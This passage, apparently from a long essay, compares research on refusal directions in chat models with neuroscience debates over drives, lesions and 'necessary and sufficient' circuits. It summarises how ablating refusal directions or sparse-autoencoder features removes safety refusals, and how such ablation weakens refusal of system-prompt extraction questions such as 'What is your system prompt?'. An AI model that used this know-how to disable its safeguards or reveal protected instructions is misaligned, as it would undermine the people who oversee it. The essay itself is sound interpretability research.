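Recent experiments with optogenetics, which uses light to activate chosen cells, have not settled the matter. In *Optogenetic Activation of a Lateral Hypothalamic-Ventral Tegmental Drive-Reward Pathway*, stimulated rats pushed cardboard aside to reach their food, and none of the nine that ate during stimulation drank when given water instead. That looks like hunger, though Valenstein's rats changed their behavior only after nights without food. *Lateral Hypothalamic GABAergic Neurons Encode and Potentiate Sucrose's Palatability* found that activating one type of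 cell in mice made them lick an empty spout if it was the nearest thing to them. These cells may promote eating and drinking movements in general.

So Valenstein's experiments showed that eating in response to the electrode is not enough to establish hunger, though they did not rule out that the electrode sometimes evokes it. They also showed that the earlier conclusion had depended partly on which objects were in the cage, since an experimenter who offers only food can record only eating. Arditi and colleagues' addition experiments have the same limitation because they counted only refusals.

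### The feeding centre

Lesion studies seemed to confirm that the brain has a hunger centre. In 1951 Anand and Brobeck found that rats with damage to the lateral hypothalamus stopped eating and drinking, and starved unless fed through a stomach tube. Because of this result and the stimulation results, the region became known as the "feeding center" (Castro, Cole and Berridge, 2015, *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger*). It appeared to be both necessary and sufficient for eating. The physiologist Eliot Stellar proposed a wider theory with separate centres for hunger, satiety, sex and sleep, but later data did not support it, according to *The role of the lateral hypothalamus and orexin in ingestive behavior*.

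Castro and colleagues explain that the early lesions of the lateral hypothalamus were large enough to reach a neighbouring structure, the ventral pallidum. In 1962 Teitelbaum and Epstein reported that rats with these lesions let sweetened milk dribble out of their mouths, as if it disgusted them. Researchers inferred that the lateral hypothalamus made food pleasant. When later experimenters made smaller lesions, only damage to the ventral pallidum turned liking into disgust.

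A lesion made with electric current also destroys nerve fibres that only pass through the area. Some of the fibres that cross the lateral hypothalamus carry dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in motivation and movement. Urstadt and Berridge (2020), in *Optogenetic mapping of feeding and self-stimulation within the lateral hypothalamus of the rat*, note that destroying these fibres is enough to stop rats from eating and also causes sensory neglect, a failure to respond to things around them. The rats may therefore starve partly because of a general loss of activation rather than a specific loss of hunger.

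The correction overturned the claim that the lesion had removed only hunger, but not the finding that it stopped rats from eating. Rats also stop eating when experimenters kill cells in the lateral hypothalamus with toxins that largely spare passing fibres, and Urstadt and Berridge still see strong evidence that the region is necessary for food intake.

Ablating a direction raises a similar worry. It removes everything represented along r̂, whether or not it relates to refusal, much as a lesion cuts every fibre passing through the site. The evidence for refusal is better than the early evidence for the feeding centre. A chat model under ablation still answers questions and does mathematics about as well as before, so a general loss of activation can't explain why it stops refusing. But tests of general ability could easily miss a narrower side effect, such as a weaker representation of danger.

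### The dispute over "necessary and sufficient"

Optogenetics made it much easier to switch groups of neurons on and off, and claims that some circuit is "necessary and sufficient" for a behaviour multiplied. In *Causal circuit explanations of behavior*, Gomez-Marin (2016) argues that these claims confuse what the experimenter does with what the animal does. Calling a circuit sufficient for a cat to chase a mouse means that a scientist could produce a chase by activating it in a cat that already had everything else in place. He therefore prefers the terms "relative" sufficiency and "contingent" necessity. He concludes that "to intervene is not to explain", and warns that spare pathways, or an animal's adjustment to the disturbance, can produce misleading results in either direction.

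The conclusion is too strong if it means that interventions contribute nothing to an explanation. Gomez-Marin's alternatives include a theory of behaviour and an account of circular causation between animal and environment. Those may be good goals for neuroscience, but finding out whether a behaviour has one source or three will require further interventions at different places. His distinction is still useful for refusal, because knowing that adding r̂ is enough to produce a refusal does not tell us how the model normally arrives at one.

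Wolff and Ölveczky (2018) take a more moderate view in *The promise and perils of causal circuit manipulations*. They accept that manipulating circuits can inform models of brain function, but find the results hard to interpret when a function is spread over a large network. Refusal may well be such a function, because many components contribute to the projection onto r̂.

Yoshihara and Yoshihara object partly on logical grounds. Having four equal sides and four equal angles is necessary and sufficient for a polygon to be a square, but an experiment on a gene or a neuron doesn't establish anything comparable. Their main objection is to the word "sufficient". Activating one neuron may be enough to trigger an effect but not to carry it out, so they recommend verbs such as "triggers" or "promotes". These verbs suit the refusal experiments rather well, because adding the direction triggered Gemma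 7B's refusal to list the benefits of yoga, but the rest of the model had to generate the sentence and the reason given in it.

Anderson and Sternberg answer that geneticists use "necessary and sufficient" as shorthand for the results of two experiments and have never used it as a definition. One experiment removes a gene's function, and the other increases it or introduces it where it is normally absent. Biologists who call a gene sufficient don't mean that it would work in isolation. Anderson and Sternberg seem right about the wording.

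Their defence is also compatible with the substantive criticism. When researchers activate a population of neurons and later inhibit the same population, different cells within it may be responsible for the two effects. Some causes are also only permissive, like petrol, which a car needs in order to move but which doesn't make it go faster. The accelerator is instructive, because pressing it harder increases the speed. The refusal direction resembles the accelerator, because increasing it produces refusals. But motor neurons are instructive too, since driving them harder produces a stronger contraction, so an instructive effect does not show that the direction is a motive rather than an output path.

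Anderson and Sternberg call tests of necessity and sufficiency "a critical first step, not a solution". They give the example of scientists studying the body's daily clock, who spent years on genes and proteins that rose and fell with the clock but did not drive it. The scientists found the genes that did through interventions. Similarly, a chat model's activations presumably differ along many directions between harmful and harmless requests, and most of those directions may have no effect on refusal. Once researchers find one that does, they know where to look next.

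### Where a transformer is unlike a nervous system

The refusal direction is like Sherrington's motor neurons in that many signals can converge on it, but the two systems are connected differently. A muscle's only input comes from its motor neurons, while every layer of a transformer reads from the residual stream and adds to it. A danger signal that enters the stream at layer 10 is available to layer 11 and, unless something cancels it, to layer 30, so it can affect the reply without changing the projection onto r̂.

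The refusal direction also isn't at the last stage, since more layers follow the ones that Arditi and colleagues selected. The closest thing to a motor neuron is the vector that leaves the last layer. That vector is a common path for everything the model writes, including recipes as well as refusals, so calling it a bottleneck would explain nothing about refusal in particular. The refusal direction is more like a command system than a motor neuron because it comes earlier and has a narrower effect than that final vector.

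Unlike a direction, a motor neuron also has a boundary that exists whether or not anyone studies it. Researchers obtain r̂ by averaging over chosen prompts, and Wollschläger and colleagues found whole regions of other directions that control refusal. Anatomists could count the inputs to a motor neuron under a microscope, but the inputs to a direction depend partly on which direction the researcher has picked.

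Transformers make up for this by being far easier to experiment on. An electrode's current spreads to passing fibres, no two lesions are quite alike, and a damaged animal may recover or find another way to do the same thing. In a chat model, researchers can subtract exactly the component they specify and rerun the same prompt with and without it. Valenstein's rats changed over several nights of stimulation, but a chat model's parameters stay fixed while it answers, so it starts each trial in the same condition if its context is empty.

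Researchers can also record every activation in a language model between the intervention and the reply. Grace Lindsay, writing in The Transmitter, blames many false claims of sufficiency on neuroscientists' inability to see the state of the circuits downstream of the area they activate. This was less of a problem for the first work on command neurons because those cells lay only a synapse or two from a simple behaviour.

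However, only the intervention itself is exact, and it still affects later layers in ways the researcher did not choose. It can also be unnatural, because directional ablation holds the projection at zero for every token and every layer, which might never happen when a chat model responds to a request.

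## How have animal researchers tested whether a behaviour has one drive?

Valenstein's rats switched from eating to drinking or gnawing under the same electrical brain stimulation, so one kind of response is poor evidence of a drive. Neal Miller, whose stimulated rats left a drinking tube to look for food, had argued in the 1950s that researchers should produce a supposed drive in several ways, measure it in several ways, and accept a single drive only if the measures agree.

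### Miller's argument from thirst

Most learning theorists of the time treated a drive as an intervening variable, a quantity that is not directly observed but links what an experimenter does to an animal with how the animal then behaves. *Eating and drinking as a function of maintenance schedule* describes the usual procedure, in which the experimenter makes an animal thirsty by withholding water for a stated number of hours, then measures its thirst through some class of behaviour.

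A drive explains nothing if researchers have only one treatment and one measure. Suppose a rat drinks after a day without water. If drinking is our only evidence that the rat is thirsty, saying that it drank because it was thirsty adds nothing to what we observed.

In a 1959 chapter, Miller gave an example with three treatments and three measures. An experimenter can make a rat thirsty by withholding water, feeding it dry food, or injecting it with salt solution, which draws water out of its cells. The experimenter can then measure how much the rat drinks, how fast it presses a bar for water, and how much quinine (a bitter substance) it takes to make the rat stop drinking. An explanation without a drive needs nine links, one from each treatment to each measure. If all three treatments raise one variable, thirst, and thirst determines all three measures, six links are enough.

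In general, m treatments and n measures need m × n direct links, or m + n links through a single variable. The single variable is more economical only when there are enough of both:

| Treatments | Measures | Direct links | Links through one variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 10 |

The 2024 refusal experiments resemble the second row. Arditi and colleagues used harmful requests from ten categories, but refusal was the only motivated response they measured. Adding a single goal behind all ten categories would therefore add a link rather than removing any. Unlike Miller, they could observe one variable between the requests and the refusal, the projection onto r̂, so the link count applies only to a further variable that we might place behind it.

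Miller's argument from economy is weaker than his other argument, that a single variable makes a prediction that could turn out false. Suppose rats drink equally after 12 hours without water and after a certain dose of salt. If one variable controls all three measures, the two groups are equally thirsty, so they should also press the bar equally fast and tolerate equally bitter water. Nine separate links would allow any combination of results. The measures can still rise at different rates, because stomach capacity limits how much a rat can drink, while nothing similar limits how bitter a drink it will accept. Researchers therefore have to compare the treatments at levels where no measure has reached its ceiling.

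A successful prediction does not settle what the middle variable is. MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948) distinguished intervening variables, which only summarise relations between observations, from hypothetical constructs, which are supposed to exist inside the animal. Needing fewer links is a good reason to use an intervening variable, but a hypothetical construct also requires something in the brain that behaves as the theory says. Research on refusal went in the opposite order, starting from an internal quantity.

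### Where the measures disagreed

Different measures of hunger sometimes gave conflicting results. In 1950 Miller, Bailey and Stevenson studied rats with damage to the ventromedial hypothalamus. Rats with this damage overeat and become obese, so they would seem extremely hungry if hunger were measured by the amount eaten. But they worked less hard for food than normal rats did, and a smaller amount of quinine put them off eating. The researchers' title described this as decreased "hunger" but increased food intake. In 1955 Miller published a paper on the shortcomings of food consumption as a measure of hunger.

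Different measures of thirst also gave different results. Hsiao and Rasmussen looked for the explanation in how an aversive factor affects the amount rats drink (*Why does a variety of measures of thirst yield different results?*, 1968). Some physiologists thought the field already had too many theoretical variables. Johnson, writing in a debate about drinking, used the subtitle of *The analysis of drinking behavior* (1979) to call for defined physiological parameters instead of "proliferating constructs".

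Such a disagreement could mean that no single variable lies behind the measures, or that one does but each measure is also affected by something else. For example, an animal's tolerance of quinine depends on how fussy it is as well as how hungry it is. A large dose of salt might make a rat feel ill as well as thirsty, so it would press the bar more slowly than if it were only thirsty.

The second interpretation is often reasonable, but a researcher who used it to explain every disagreement could never discover that the single-drive hypothesis was wrong. The extra influence therefore needs its own test. For instance, if salt makes rats feel ill, it should also slow their bar pressing for something unrelated to thirst. The same problem would arise if removing the refusal direction stopped a chat model from refusing but left its safety warnings unchanged. A defender of a single goal could say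 that warnings also depend on politeness or a habit of thoroughness, but would need evidence for that.

### Hinde's objections

The ethologist Robert Hinde made a broader case against drives in *Unitary drives* (1959). Researchers used the word for different things, including a physiological state, a source of energy and a mere label for changes in behaviour. Hinde mainly objected to the assumption that activities which serve the same function also share a cause. A nesting bird gathers material, carries it and shapes the nest, all of which contributes to reproduction. But these activities may respond to different hormones and to different stimuli from the nest. Attributing them all to a "nest-building drive" assumes that they share a cause, which is what researchers should be investigating.

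Hinde also pointed out that different measures of a supposedly single drive often correlate poorly. He worried that researchers who had named a drive would feel they had explained the behaviour and stop looking for its mechanisms. Kupfermann and Weiss later had a similar worry about the label "command neuron". Hinde accepted, though, that the concept of a drive could be useful early in research.

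*"Unitary drives" revisited* (1972) replied to Hinde. A defender of drives can accept much of what Hinde said. Poor correlations count against a drive that completely determines every measure, but a drive could be one important influence among several, just as a country's interest rate affects house prices, investment and the exchange rate without making them move in step. Hinde's doubts about function are harder to answer, because showing that several activities serve one end doesn't show that they share a cause.

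Likewise, a chat model's refusal to explain how to build a bomb and its warning about a smell of gas both tend to prevent harm, but calling both "harmlessness" does not show that they share a cause.

### Competing activities need a common scale

An animal with several motives often cannot act on all of them at once. In *The behavioural final common path* (1975), McFarland and Sibly extended Sherrington's idea of a final common path from muscles to whole activities. In their model, each possible activity has a tendency whose strength depends on the animal's internal state and on what is available around it, and the animal performs the activity with the strongest tendency. To compare eating with drinking, the animal must in effect put both tendencies on the same scale.

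Suppose that each tendency is the internal need multiplied by the strength of the external cue. A rat with a hunger of 6 sees a little food, with a cue strength of 0.5, and has a thirst of 4 next to a full water bottle, with a cue strength of 1. Then

eating tendency = 6 × 0.5 = 3

drinking tendency = 4 × 1 = 4

so the rat drinks. If we add more food and raise its cue strength to 0.8, the eating tendency rises to 4.8 and the rat eats instead, although it is no hungrier than before.

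Different combinations of hunger and cue strength can produce the same tendency. A hunger of 6 with a cue of 0.5 gives a tendency of 3, and so does a hunger of 3 with a cue of 1. McFarland and Sibly joined such points into curves they called motivational isoclines. Someone who recorded only the final tendency could not tell where on the curve the animal was.

A rat compares hunger and thirst on a common scale, but they are still two motives, because food reduces hunger and water reduces thirst. So when we find one quantity that decides between two responses, we have found where the choice is made, but we still need to find out how many motives influenced it.

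A chat model also has to choose, at the start of a reply, whether to begin refusing or complying, and to do so it must somehow combine the reasons on each side. This does not strictly require a single internal variable, because activities could inhibit each other in pairs and still produce consistent choices. The existence of a single refusal direction therefore does not follow from McFarland and Sibly's argument alone.

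### Do hunger neurons do more than make mice eat?

Researchers can now look for a drive in particular cells. AGRP neurons, in the hypothalamus, become more active when the body is short of energy. Activating them makes a well-fed mouse eat within minutes, and silencing them suppresses eating. These results parallel those for refusal and its direction, so they could mean either that the cells produce hunger or that they only trigger eating.

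Betley, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal*, separated these possibilities by testing what mice would learn when eating could not satisfy the need, or when there was no food. Hunger is unpleasant for people, and if the neurons produce something similar in mice, the mice should learn to avoid whatever accompanies the neurons' activity.

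In one experiment, well-fed mice ate two differently flavoured gels with no nutritional value, and the researchers activated the neurons with light while the mice ate one of them. The mice came to like that flavour less. The researchers then tested mice on restricted food, at 85–90% of their normal weight. This time they instead silenced the neurons while the mice ate one of the flavours, and the mice came to prefer it.

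The same effect occurred with places. The researchers let 12 mice explore a two-sided chamber and switched on the light whenever a mouse entered one side. Over seven sessions, the mice learned to avoid that side, and they still preferred the other in a later test without the light. The chamber contained no food, so differences in eating could not explain the preference. When the researchers instead silenced the neurons whenever a mouse was on one side, food-restricted mice spent more time there, but mice with unlimited food did not. This suggests that silencing attracted mice only when it relieved hunger.

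However, the mice never learned to press a lever or poke their noses into a port to switch the stimulation off, and hungry mice never learned to do so to silence the neurons. Betley and colleagues conclude that the signal is much less aversive than an electric shock. If a drive had to be able to teach any action, these neurons would not qualify, even though they changed which flavours and places the mice preferred. So failure to learn one response is weak evidence against a drive, especially if the reward arrives slowly. Stimulating these neurons takes minutes to make a mouse eat.

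The researchers trained mice to press a lever for food pellets, with each pellet requiring more presses than the last. They then compared 11 food-restricted mice with 11 well-fed mice whose hunger neurons they stimulated. In the first session, the two groups pressed about equally. The food-restricted mice kept this up for 15 sessions, while the stimulated mice pressed less and less, until they were almost as inactive as well-fed mice without stimulation. This decline was most noticeable when pellets required many presses.

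Betley and colleagues attribute the drop in lever pressing to the light staying on for the whole two-hour session, including 80 minutes after the levers were no longer available. Eating could not switch off the unpleasant signal, so food gradually lost its value as a way of ending it. But under the same extended stimulation, mice ate as much freely available food as before. A researcher would therefore have concluded that hunger was undiminished or that it had almost disappeared, depending on whether they measured only free eating or only work for food.

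Miller faced the same problem with less advanced equipment. The two measures agreed at first and then diverged as the mice had time to learn that food brought no relief, so the disagreement doesn't refute a hunger drive. It does show that measures can be compared fairly only when the animals have had the same experience, and these two groups no longer had by the fifteenth session.

Researchers also disagree about how the neurons motivate eating. When hungry mice received food, 106 of 110 recorded neurons rapidly became less active, and the decline began before the first bite. Seeing a pellet they couldn't reach had almost as large an effect. It is odd for a hunger signal to fade just as the meal starts. In *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* (2016), researchers stimulated the cells before food was available and then stopped. The mice came to prefer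 foods that followed this stimulation, and a single trial was enough to make them overeat such a food later. On this account, the cells leave behind a lasting signal that makes food more attractive. The two accounts may describe different moments, since Betley's mice learned about flavours and places during the stimulation and these mice learned about food after it. Under either account, the neurons influence learning and choice as well as the movements of eating.

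Betley and colleagues similarly activated thirst neurons in the subfornical organ, another brain region, and mice drank more water but ate no more food. The mice also learned to avoid the side of a chamber where the stimulation occurred. *The forebrain thirst circuit drives drinking through negative reinforcement* describes these neurons as necessary and sufficient for drinking, but treats how they motivate it as an open question even after the experiment by Betley and colleagues. Mice might drink to end an unpleasant state, or they might drink for some other reason and also find the state unpleasant. Tests of necessity and sufficiency could not distinguish between these explanations.

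### Seeking a fight and carrying out an attack

Research on aggression allows a clearer comparison between something like a drive and something like an output path, because mice will work for a chance to fight. *Ventromedial Hypothalamus and the Generation of Aggression* explains that silencing the VMHvl, a small part of the ventromedial hypothalamus, abolishes natural attacks between males, while activating it makes males attack females and even inanimate objects. Those results did not show whether the region only triggers attacks or also makes a mouse seek chances to attack.

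Falkner, Grosenick and colleagues (2016), in *Hypothalamic control of male aggression-seeking behavior*, gave male mice two ports to poke with their noses. Poking one port brought a weaker male into the cage about five seconds later for a brief encounter, while poking the other did nothing. Of 76 mice, 43 learned to favour the port that brought in the weaker male, and on the last day of training they attacked on about 97% of trials.

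Poking a port is not a natural part of fighting, and the mice did it before the rival was there to provoke them. Control experiments showed that they were poking for the chance to attack a submissive male. They poked less when the rival arrived inside a perforated enclosure, where they could meet him but not attack him, and less when he had not learned to submit. When the researchers switched which port brought the rival, the mice switched too, whereas a mouse with only a habit of poking on the left would have kept poking there.

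The researchers then silenced the VMHvl in six trained mice. The mice poked less for a rival and attacked less in a standard test of aggression. They did not poke less for water, so they had not become sluggish or forgotten how to use a port. Weak stimulation made mice poke sooner and bite more often in the fight that followed, even though the stimulating light went off at the poke. In a separate test where each new encounter required more pokes than the last, stimulation increased the number of pokes mice were willing to make for an encounter.

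Many neurons in the VMHvl were involved in both phases. Of 24 cells that became more active around the poke, 19 also became more active during the encounter. Unlike activating the hunger neurons, stimulating this site seemed neither unpleasant nor pleasant. Mice neither avoided nor preferred a chamber where they received the stimulation, so unpleasantness is not a reliable sign of a drive.

Inactivating the next stage of the circuit has a narrower effect. The lateral periaqueductal grey (lPAG) is a midbrain area that receives excitatory signals from the VMHvl. In *PAG neurons encode a simplified action-selective signal during aggression*, Falkner, Wei and colleagues (2019) temporarily inactivated the periaqueductal grey with a drug. Male mice spent less time attacking an intruder, but they investigated other mice for as long as before and moved at normal speed.

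Recordings fitted this pattern. In the VMHvl, activity rose both when a mouse investigated others and when it attacked, while in the lPAG it rose clearly only during attack. The researchers also recorded from 64 lPAG neurons together with the muscle that closes the jaw. For 14 of them, muscle activity increased within 60 milliseconds of the neuron firing. The lPAG population became less active when mice ate, so these cells were not simply chewing neurons. The published version of the study, *Hierarchical Representations of Aggression in a Hypothalamic-Midbrain Circuit* (2020), presents the two areas as levels of a hierarchy. A commentary, *Charting a path toward aggression* (2020), describes complex signals becoming a simplified action signal along the way.

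Both areas matter for attack, but only the evidence from the VMHvl includes learned seeking of a fight. Normal investigation of another mouse does not establish that the lPAG, the midbrain area, controls the bite without affecting the desire to fight, because investigating a mouse is not the same as trying to obtain a fight. The right test would be whether mice keep poking for a rival while the lPAG is inactive.

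Even a positive result there would give only half of a double dissociation, which is a pair of interventions that each impair a different behaviour and spare the other. Silencing the VMHvl reduces seeking and attack, as we would expect if it lies upstream of both. Researchers would still need an intervention that removes seeking but leaves attack intact. Minakuchi, Guthman and colleagues (2022), in *Independent inhibitory control mechanisms for aggressive motivation and action*, argue that the brain restrains the two separately, which makes such an intervention plausible.

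Falkner and colleagues note that suppressing activity in the VMHvl reduces investigation and sexual behaviour as well as aggression. Calling the area an aggression drive would therefore be too simple. It may contain several overlapping groups of cells with different functions.

### What counts as evidence for a drive?

These studies suggest four kinds of evidence. The first is varied means to one end. A drive should change several activities that lead to the same result, and those activities should weaken when they no longer lead to it. The weakening is essential, because Valenstein's rats showed plenty of variety but kept gnawing after the food came back. Falkner's mice did adjust when poking stopped giving them a rival they could attack. If a chat model has such a drive, one direction should affect refusals, warnings and plans, and its effects should also depend on whether those responses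 would prevent harm.

Learned responses are useful tests for a drive because an output path is unlikely to produce them. A nose poke doesn't resemble biting, so a neuron that only closed the jaw probably wouldn't affect poking. The nearest equivalent for a chat model would be an action that its safety training never connected with refusal, such as choosing whichever of two arbitrary codes cancels a dangerous order. Results with hunger neurons suggest trying more than one such action before accepting a negative result.

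Testing whether an animal will work or put up with something unpleasant to get what it seems to want helps to distinguish a motive from a trigger. A thirsty rat accepts bitter water, and a stimulated mouse makes more nose pokes for the chance to fight. Such tests also reveal differences that an easy response hides. Betley's stimulated mice went on eating free food but stopped working for pellets that took more effort to get. A chat model usually has little to lose by declining a request for malware, so a high refusal rate on such requests may reveal very little about how strongly anything pushes it to refuse. It is difficult to find a deterrent that competes with the supposed drive without weakening it directly. Salt injections had this problem because they might make a rat ill.

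The fourth kind, agreement across measures, is the most demanding and the closest to Miller's original idea. Varied means, new responses and the effort or discomfort an animal accepts can all show that a state influences more than one act. To argue that a single variable causes these effects, researchers must also increase the state in several ways and find that treatments with equal effects on one measure have equal effects on the others.

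Agreement would rule out a final common path that leads only to refusal, but it could not distinguish a single drive from a common evaluative hub. Thirst is closer to a hub, because the body detects concentrated blood and a loss of fluid volume through separate sensors, and either can make an animal look for water. Their effects differ somewhat, since an animal that has lost volume also needs salt and will accept salty water that an animal with concentrated blood would rather avoid. A researcher who offered only plain water would miss this difference.

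## Do different kinds of refusal have different sources inside the model?

Researchers have looked for separate sources of refusal, like the two sources of thirst. They sort refused requests by kind, find a direction or a set of features for each kind, and check whether removing one leaves refusals of the other kinds in place.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues studied eleven kinds of request that a chat model might refuse, using Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Six kinds concern safety or content policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Four have little to do with harm: requests that treat the model as a person, need abilities it lacks, leave out essential information or are too ambiguous to answer. The last kind comes from XSTest, a test set of unsafe requests and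 harmless ones that resemble them. For each kind, the researchers computed a difference in means from 32 such prompts and 32 harmless prompts.

Joad and colleagues compared the directions by their cosines, which are 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They describe 0.4 to 0.6 as typical. In Gemma, 18 of the 55 pairs fall in that range and 26 are higher. The directions for hate speech and crime are almost identical (0.92), while those for XSTest and incomplete requests are nearly perpendicular (−0.06). Sampling noise can't explain the differences, because directions from separate samples of the same kind had average cosines above 0.95.

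The method alone could produce a cosine of 0.5 between two refusal directions, even if the two kinds of refusal had little in common. Ten of the eleven directions are computed by subtracting an average taken from the same pool of harmless prompts. If the averages for two kinds of request and for the harmless prompts are all equally far apart, the three points form an equilateral triangle. The angle at the harmless point is then 60°, and the cosine is exactly 0.5. Two kinds of request that share nothing except being unlike the harmless prompts would therefore give a cosine typical of these results. Cosines near 0.9, like those among several of the safety categories, are better evidence of something shared.

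### Adding any direction works, but removing one often doesn't

To test the effect of adding a direction, Joad and colleagues used 200 prompts, chosen so that each model initially refused half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. Adding any of the eleven directions to Gemma raised both refusal rates above 90%. Most of the directions had a similar effect in Llama and Qwen. The clearest exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which left Qwen's rates at 50% and 47%.

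The effects were so similar partly because the researchers used strong steering. They looked for a strength that produced at least 90% refusal of harmful prompts, and this choice partly ensured high refusal rates. At 60% of the final strength, five of the six safety and policy directions already made Gemma refuse at least 99% of the harmless prompts, and the sixth made it refuse 96%, while the direction for incomplete requests made it refuse 47%. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports a similar pattern for refusals based on safety and on lack of knowledge. Adding either direction generally raised refusal, but the amount varied a lot between model families.

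Removal was more selective. After a safety direction was ablated, Gemma refused none of the test requests about crime, hate speech or inappropriate topics, but still refused 34–45% of those in the four non-safety categories. Joad and colleagues had picked prompts that Gemma refused every time before the ablation, so more than half of the non-safety refusals disappeared, although they describe these refusals as "largely intact". They reused the same prompts for Llama and Qwen without selecting the ones those models refused, so the remaining refusal rates for those models, from 11% to 49%, have no baseline for comparison.

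We would expect this asymmetry between adding and removing if several sources fed one control point. In the convergent-upstream model of Section 2, suppose one source responds to danger and another to missing information, and each adds 4 to z. Either contribution is enough to make the model refuse a harmless request. Removing the danger source doesn't stop the model from refusing a request that lacks information, because the other source still adds 4. Setting z to 0 stops both kinds of refusal.

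Geometry could produce the same asymmetry without any separate sources. Suppose refusal depends only on the projection onto one control direction, c, and a researcher's direction r has a cosine of ρ with c. If the activation's push towards refusal lies along c and has size z, then

projection onto c after adding αr = z + αρ

projection onto c after ablating r = z − ρ²z

Unless the directions coincide, ρ is less than 1 and ρ² is smaller still, so an imperfect direction is worse at removing a push than at adding one.

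| Cosine between r and c | Share of an added push that reaches c | Share of an existing push that ablation removes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.25 | 25% | 6% |

With a cosine of 0.5, adding r at a strength of 8 raises z from 0 to 4, and the model refuses a harmless request with probability 0.88. Ablating r on a harmful request lowers z only from 4 to 3, and the refusal probability falls from 0.88 to 0.73. Adding more of r can also make up for a poor match, whereas ablation can only remove the component along r that is already present.

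Another possible cause is that other parts of the model take over when one direction is missing. Joad and colleagues cite evidence of "hydra" features, which stay dormant until earlier features are suppressed. Using different vectors in the two tests may also have contributed. In Llama, the researchers took the directions for adding and for removing from different layers and token positions.

### Where the ablation results disagree

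Joad and colleagues also tested a direction built from a mixture of requests. Mixing should help, since averaging keeps what the directions share and dilutes what is specific to each. If eleven directions each have a cosine of 0.7 with c and nothing else in common, their average has a cosine of 0.96 with c, and ablating that average removes 91% of the push. The reported results fit this pattern. Ablating the mixed direction ended 69.5% of refusals in Llama, 81.1% in Gemma and 87.1% in Qwen, while no single category's direction ended more than 14.1% in Gemma. The researchers conclude that all the categories share a core.

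The main text attributes these figures to a "round-robin" direction built from requests of all eleven kinds. But according to the appendix, the Qwen figure comes from a direction built only from WildGuardMix, a collection of prompts labelled for safety. The Llama and Gemma figures come from the best of five attempts with another recipe, which draws on the different kinds but favours short questions with crisp refusals. The actual round-robin directions, made from three prompts of each kind, ended on average 35.0% of refusals in Qwen, 37.9% in Llama and 45.8% in Gemma. In Qwen the result ranged from 16.8% to 63.8% depending on the sample of prompts.

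So the evidence for a core common to all eleven kinds is weaker than the main text suggests. Still, in the mislabelled Qwen result, a direction that came only from WildGuardMix ended 75.7% of refusals in the four non-safety categories, which is hard to explain unless safety refusals and the others have something in common in that model. In Gemma, a direction made the same way ended 95.7% of safety and policy refusals but only 25.0% of the others.

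The appendix also contains two conflicting results for safety refusals in Gemma. Ablating a "safety-derived" direction ended almost all of them, but in the direction-by-direction comparison, ablating the direction for the WildGuardMix category ended only 2.5%. Both results could be right if the directions were different, and the first result would fit the recipe that ended 95.7% of these refusals. But in that case, two directions from the same collection of prompts differed far more in their effects than the directions for hate speech and missing information did. Whether ablation worked would then depend heavily on how the researchers chose the prompts, and a failure would be weak evidence about the sources of refusal.

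If different kinds of refusal have separate sources, removing one source should stop refusals of that kind, even if it affects no others. The appendix allows a rough check. In Gemma, ablating the direction for requests that treat the model as a person ended 1.6% of refusals, or one in 64, in the group of four categories that includes those requests. Ablating the hate speech direction ended 0.6% of safety and policy refusals. Unless something else in the model compensated, neither kind of refusal depends on its own direction.

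Joad and colleagues also argue for a common core using sparse autoencoder features. For each category, they listed the 1,000 features that were active more often on refused requests than on harmless ones. Out of 16,384 features, between 878 and 893 appeared in all eleven lists, depending on the layer. The overlap is large, but the same pool of harmless prompts helped determine ten of the lists. If fewer than 1,000 features were more active on refusals, tied features would also have filled the remaining places, perhaps the same ones each time. A shared feature also may not have a single meaning. When the researchers had a language model label the features, it labeled one as "malware and doxxing requests" for prompts about crime and as a request to translate or transcribe attached media for prompts beyond the tested model's abilities.

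### Harmful requests and questions about the system prompt

In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) provide better evidence of selective removal. They compared harmful requests with questions about the model's own instructions, such as "What is your system prompt?", and with ordinary factual questions. At layer 20 of 42 in Gemma 2 9B, they identified 250 sparse autoencoder features associated with harmful requests and 250 associated with system-prompt questions. They then set one group of features to zero while the model replied.

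| Features ablated | Refusal of harmful requests | Refusal of system-prompt questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Harmful-request features | 55% | 100% |
| System-prompt features | 95% | 35% |

Ablating random features changed nothing, and the model still answered all the factual questions. This is a double dissociation, and it resembles what we would see in the convergent-upstream model if we switched off the danger source in one experiment and the disclosure source in another.

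Khindkar and Povarova measured the fall to 35% by matching phrases, but the change looked smaller when they had another language model sort the replies. Before ablation, 65% of the replies to system-prompt questions were formal refusals and 35% were deflections, which avoid answering more politely, for example by changing the subject. After ablation of the system-prompt features, 40% were formal refusals, 50% were deflections and 10% were neither, so deflections had replaced most of the lost refusals. For harmful requests, by contrast, the share of replies that were neither rose from 0 to 25%.

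It is also unclear how many of the system-prompt replies were refusals to begin with. In one, the unmodified model said it did not have "hidden instructions" in the way a program might, which could be an answer to the question rather than a refusal.

### Two circuits or one refuser?

Khindkar and Povarova consider two explanations for the dissociation. Gemma may have two separate circuits that each produce refusals, or it may have two classifiers, one for harmful requests and one for questions about itself, that feed a single refusal mechanism. Only the second explanation includes a shared bottleneck.

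To find out, they repeated the ablations at layers 9 and 31 and rated each reply's compliance from 0 to 5. The numbers below are the increases in compliance with the kind of request each group of features was chosen for.

| Features ablated | Layer 9 | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful-request features | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| System-prompt features | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The system-prompt features seem to matter early, while the harmful-request features have almost no effect until layer 20. Khindkar and Povarova conclude that the results favour two circuits. But two classifiers could operate at different depths and still feed the same refusal mechanism.

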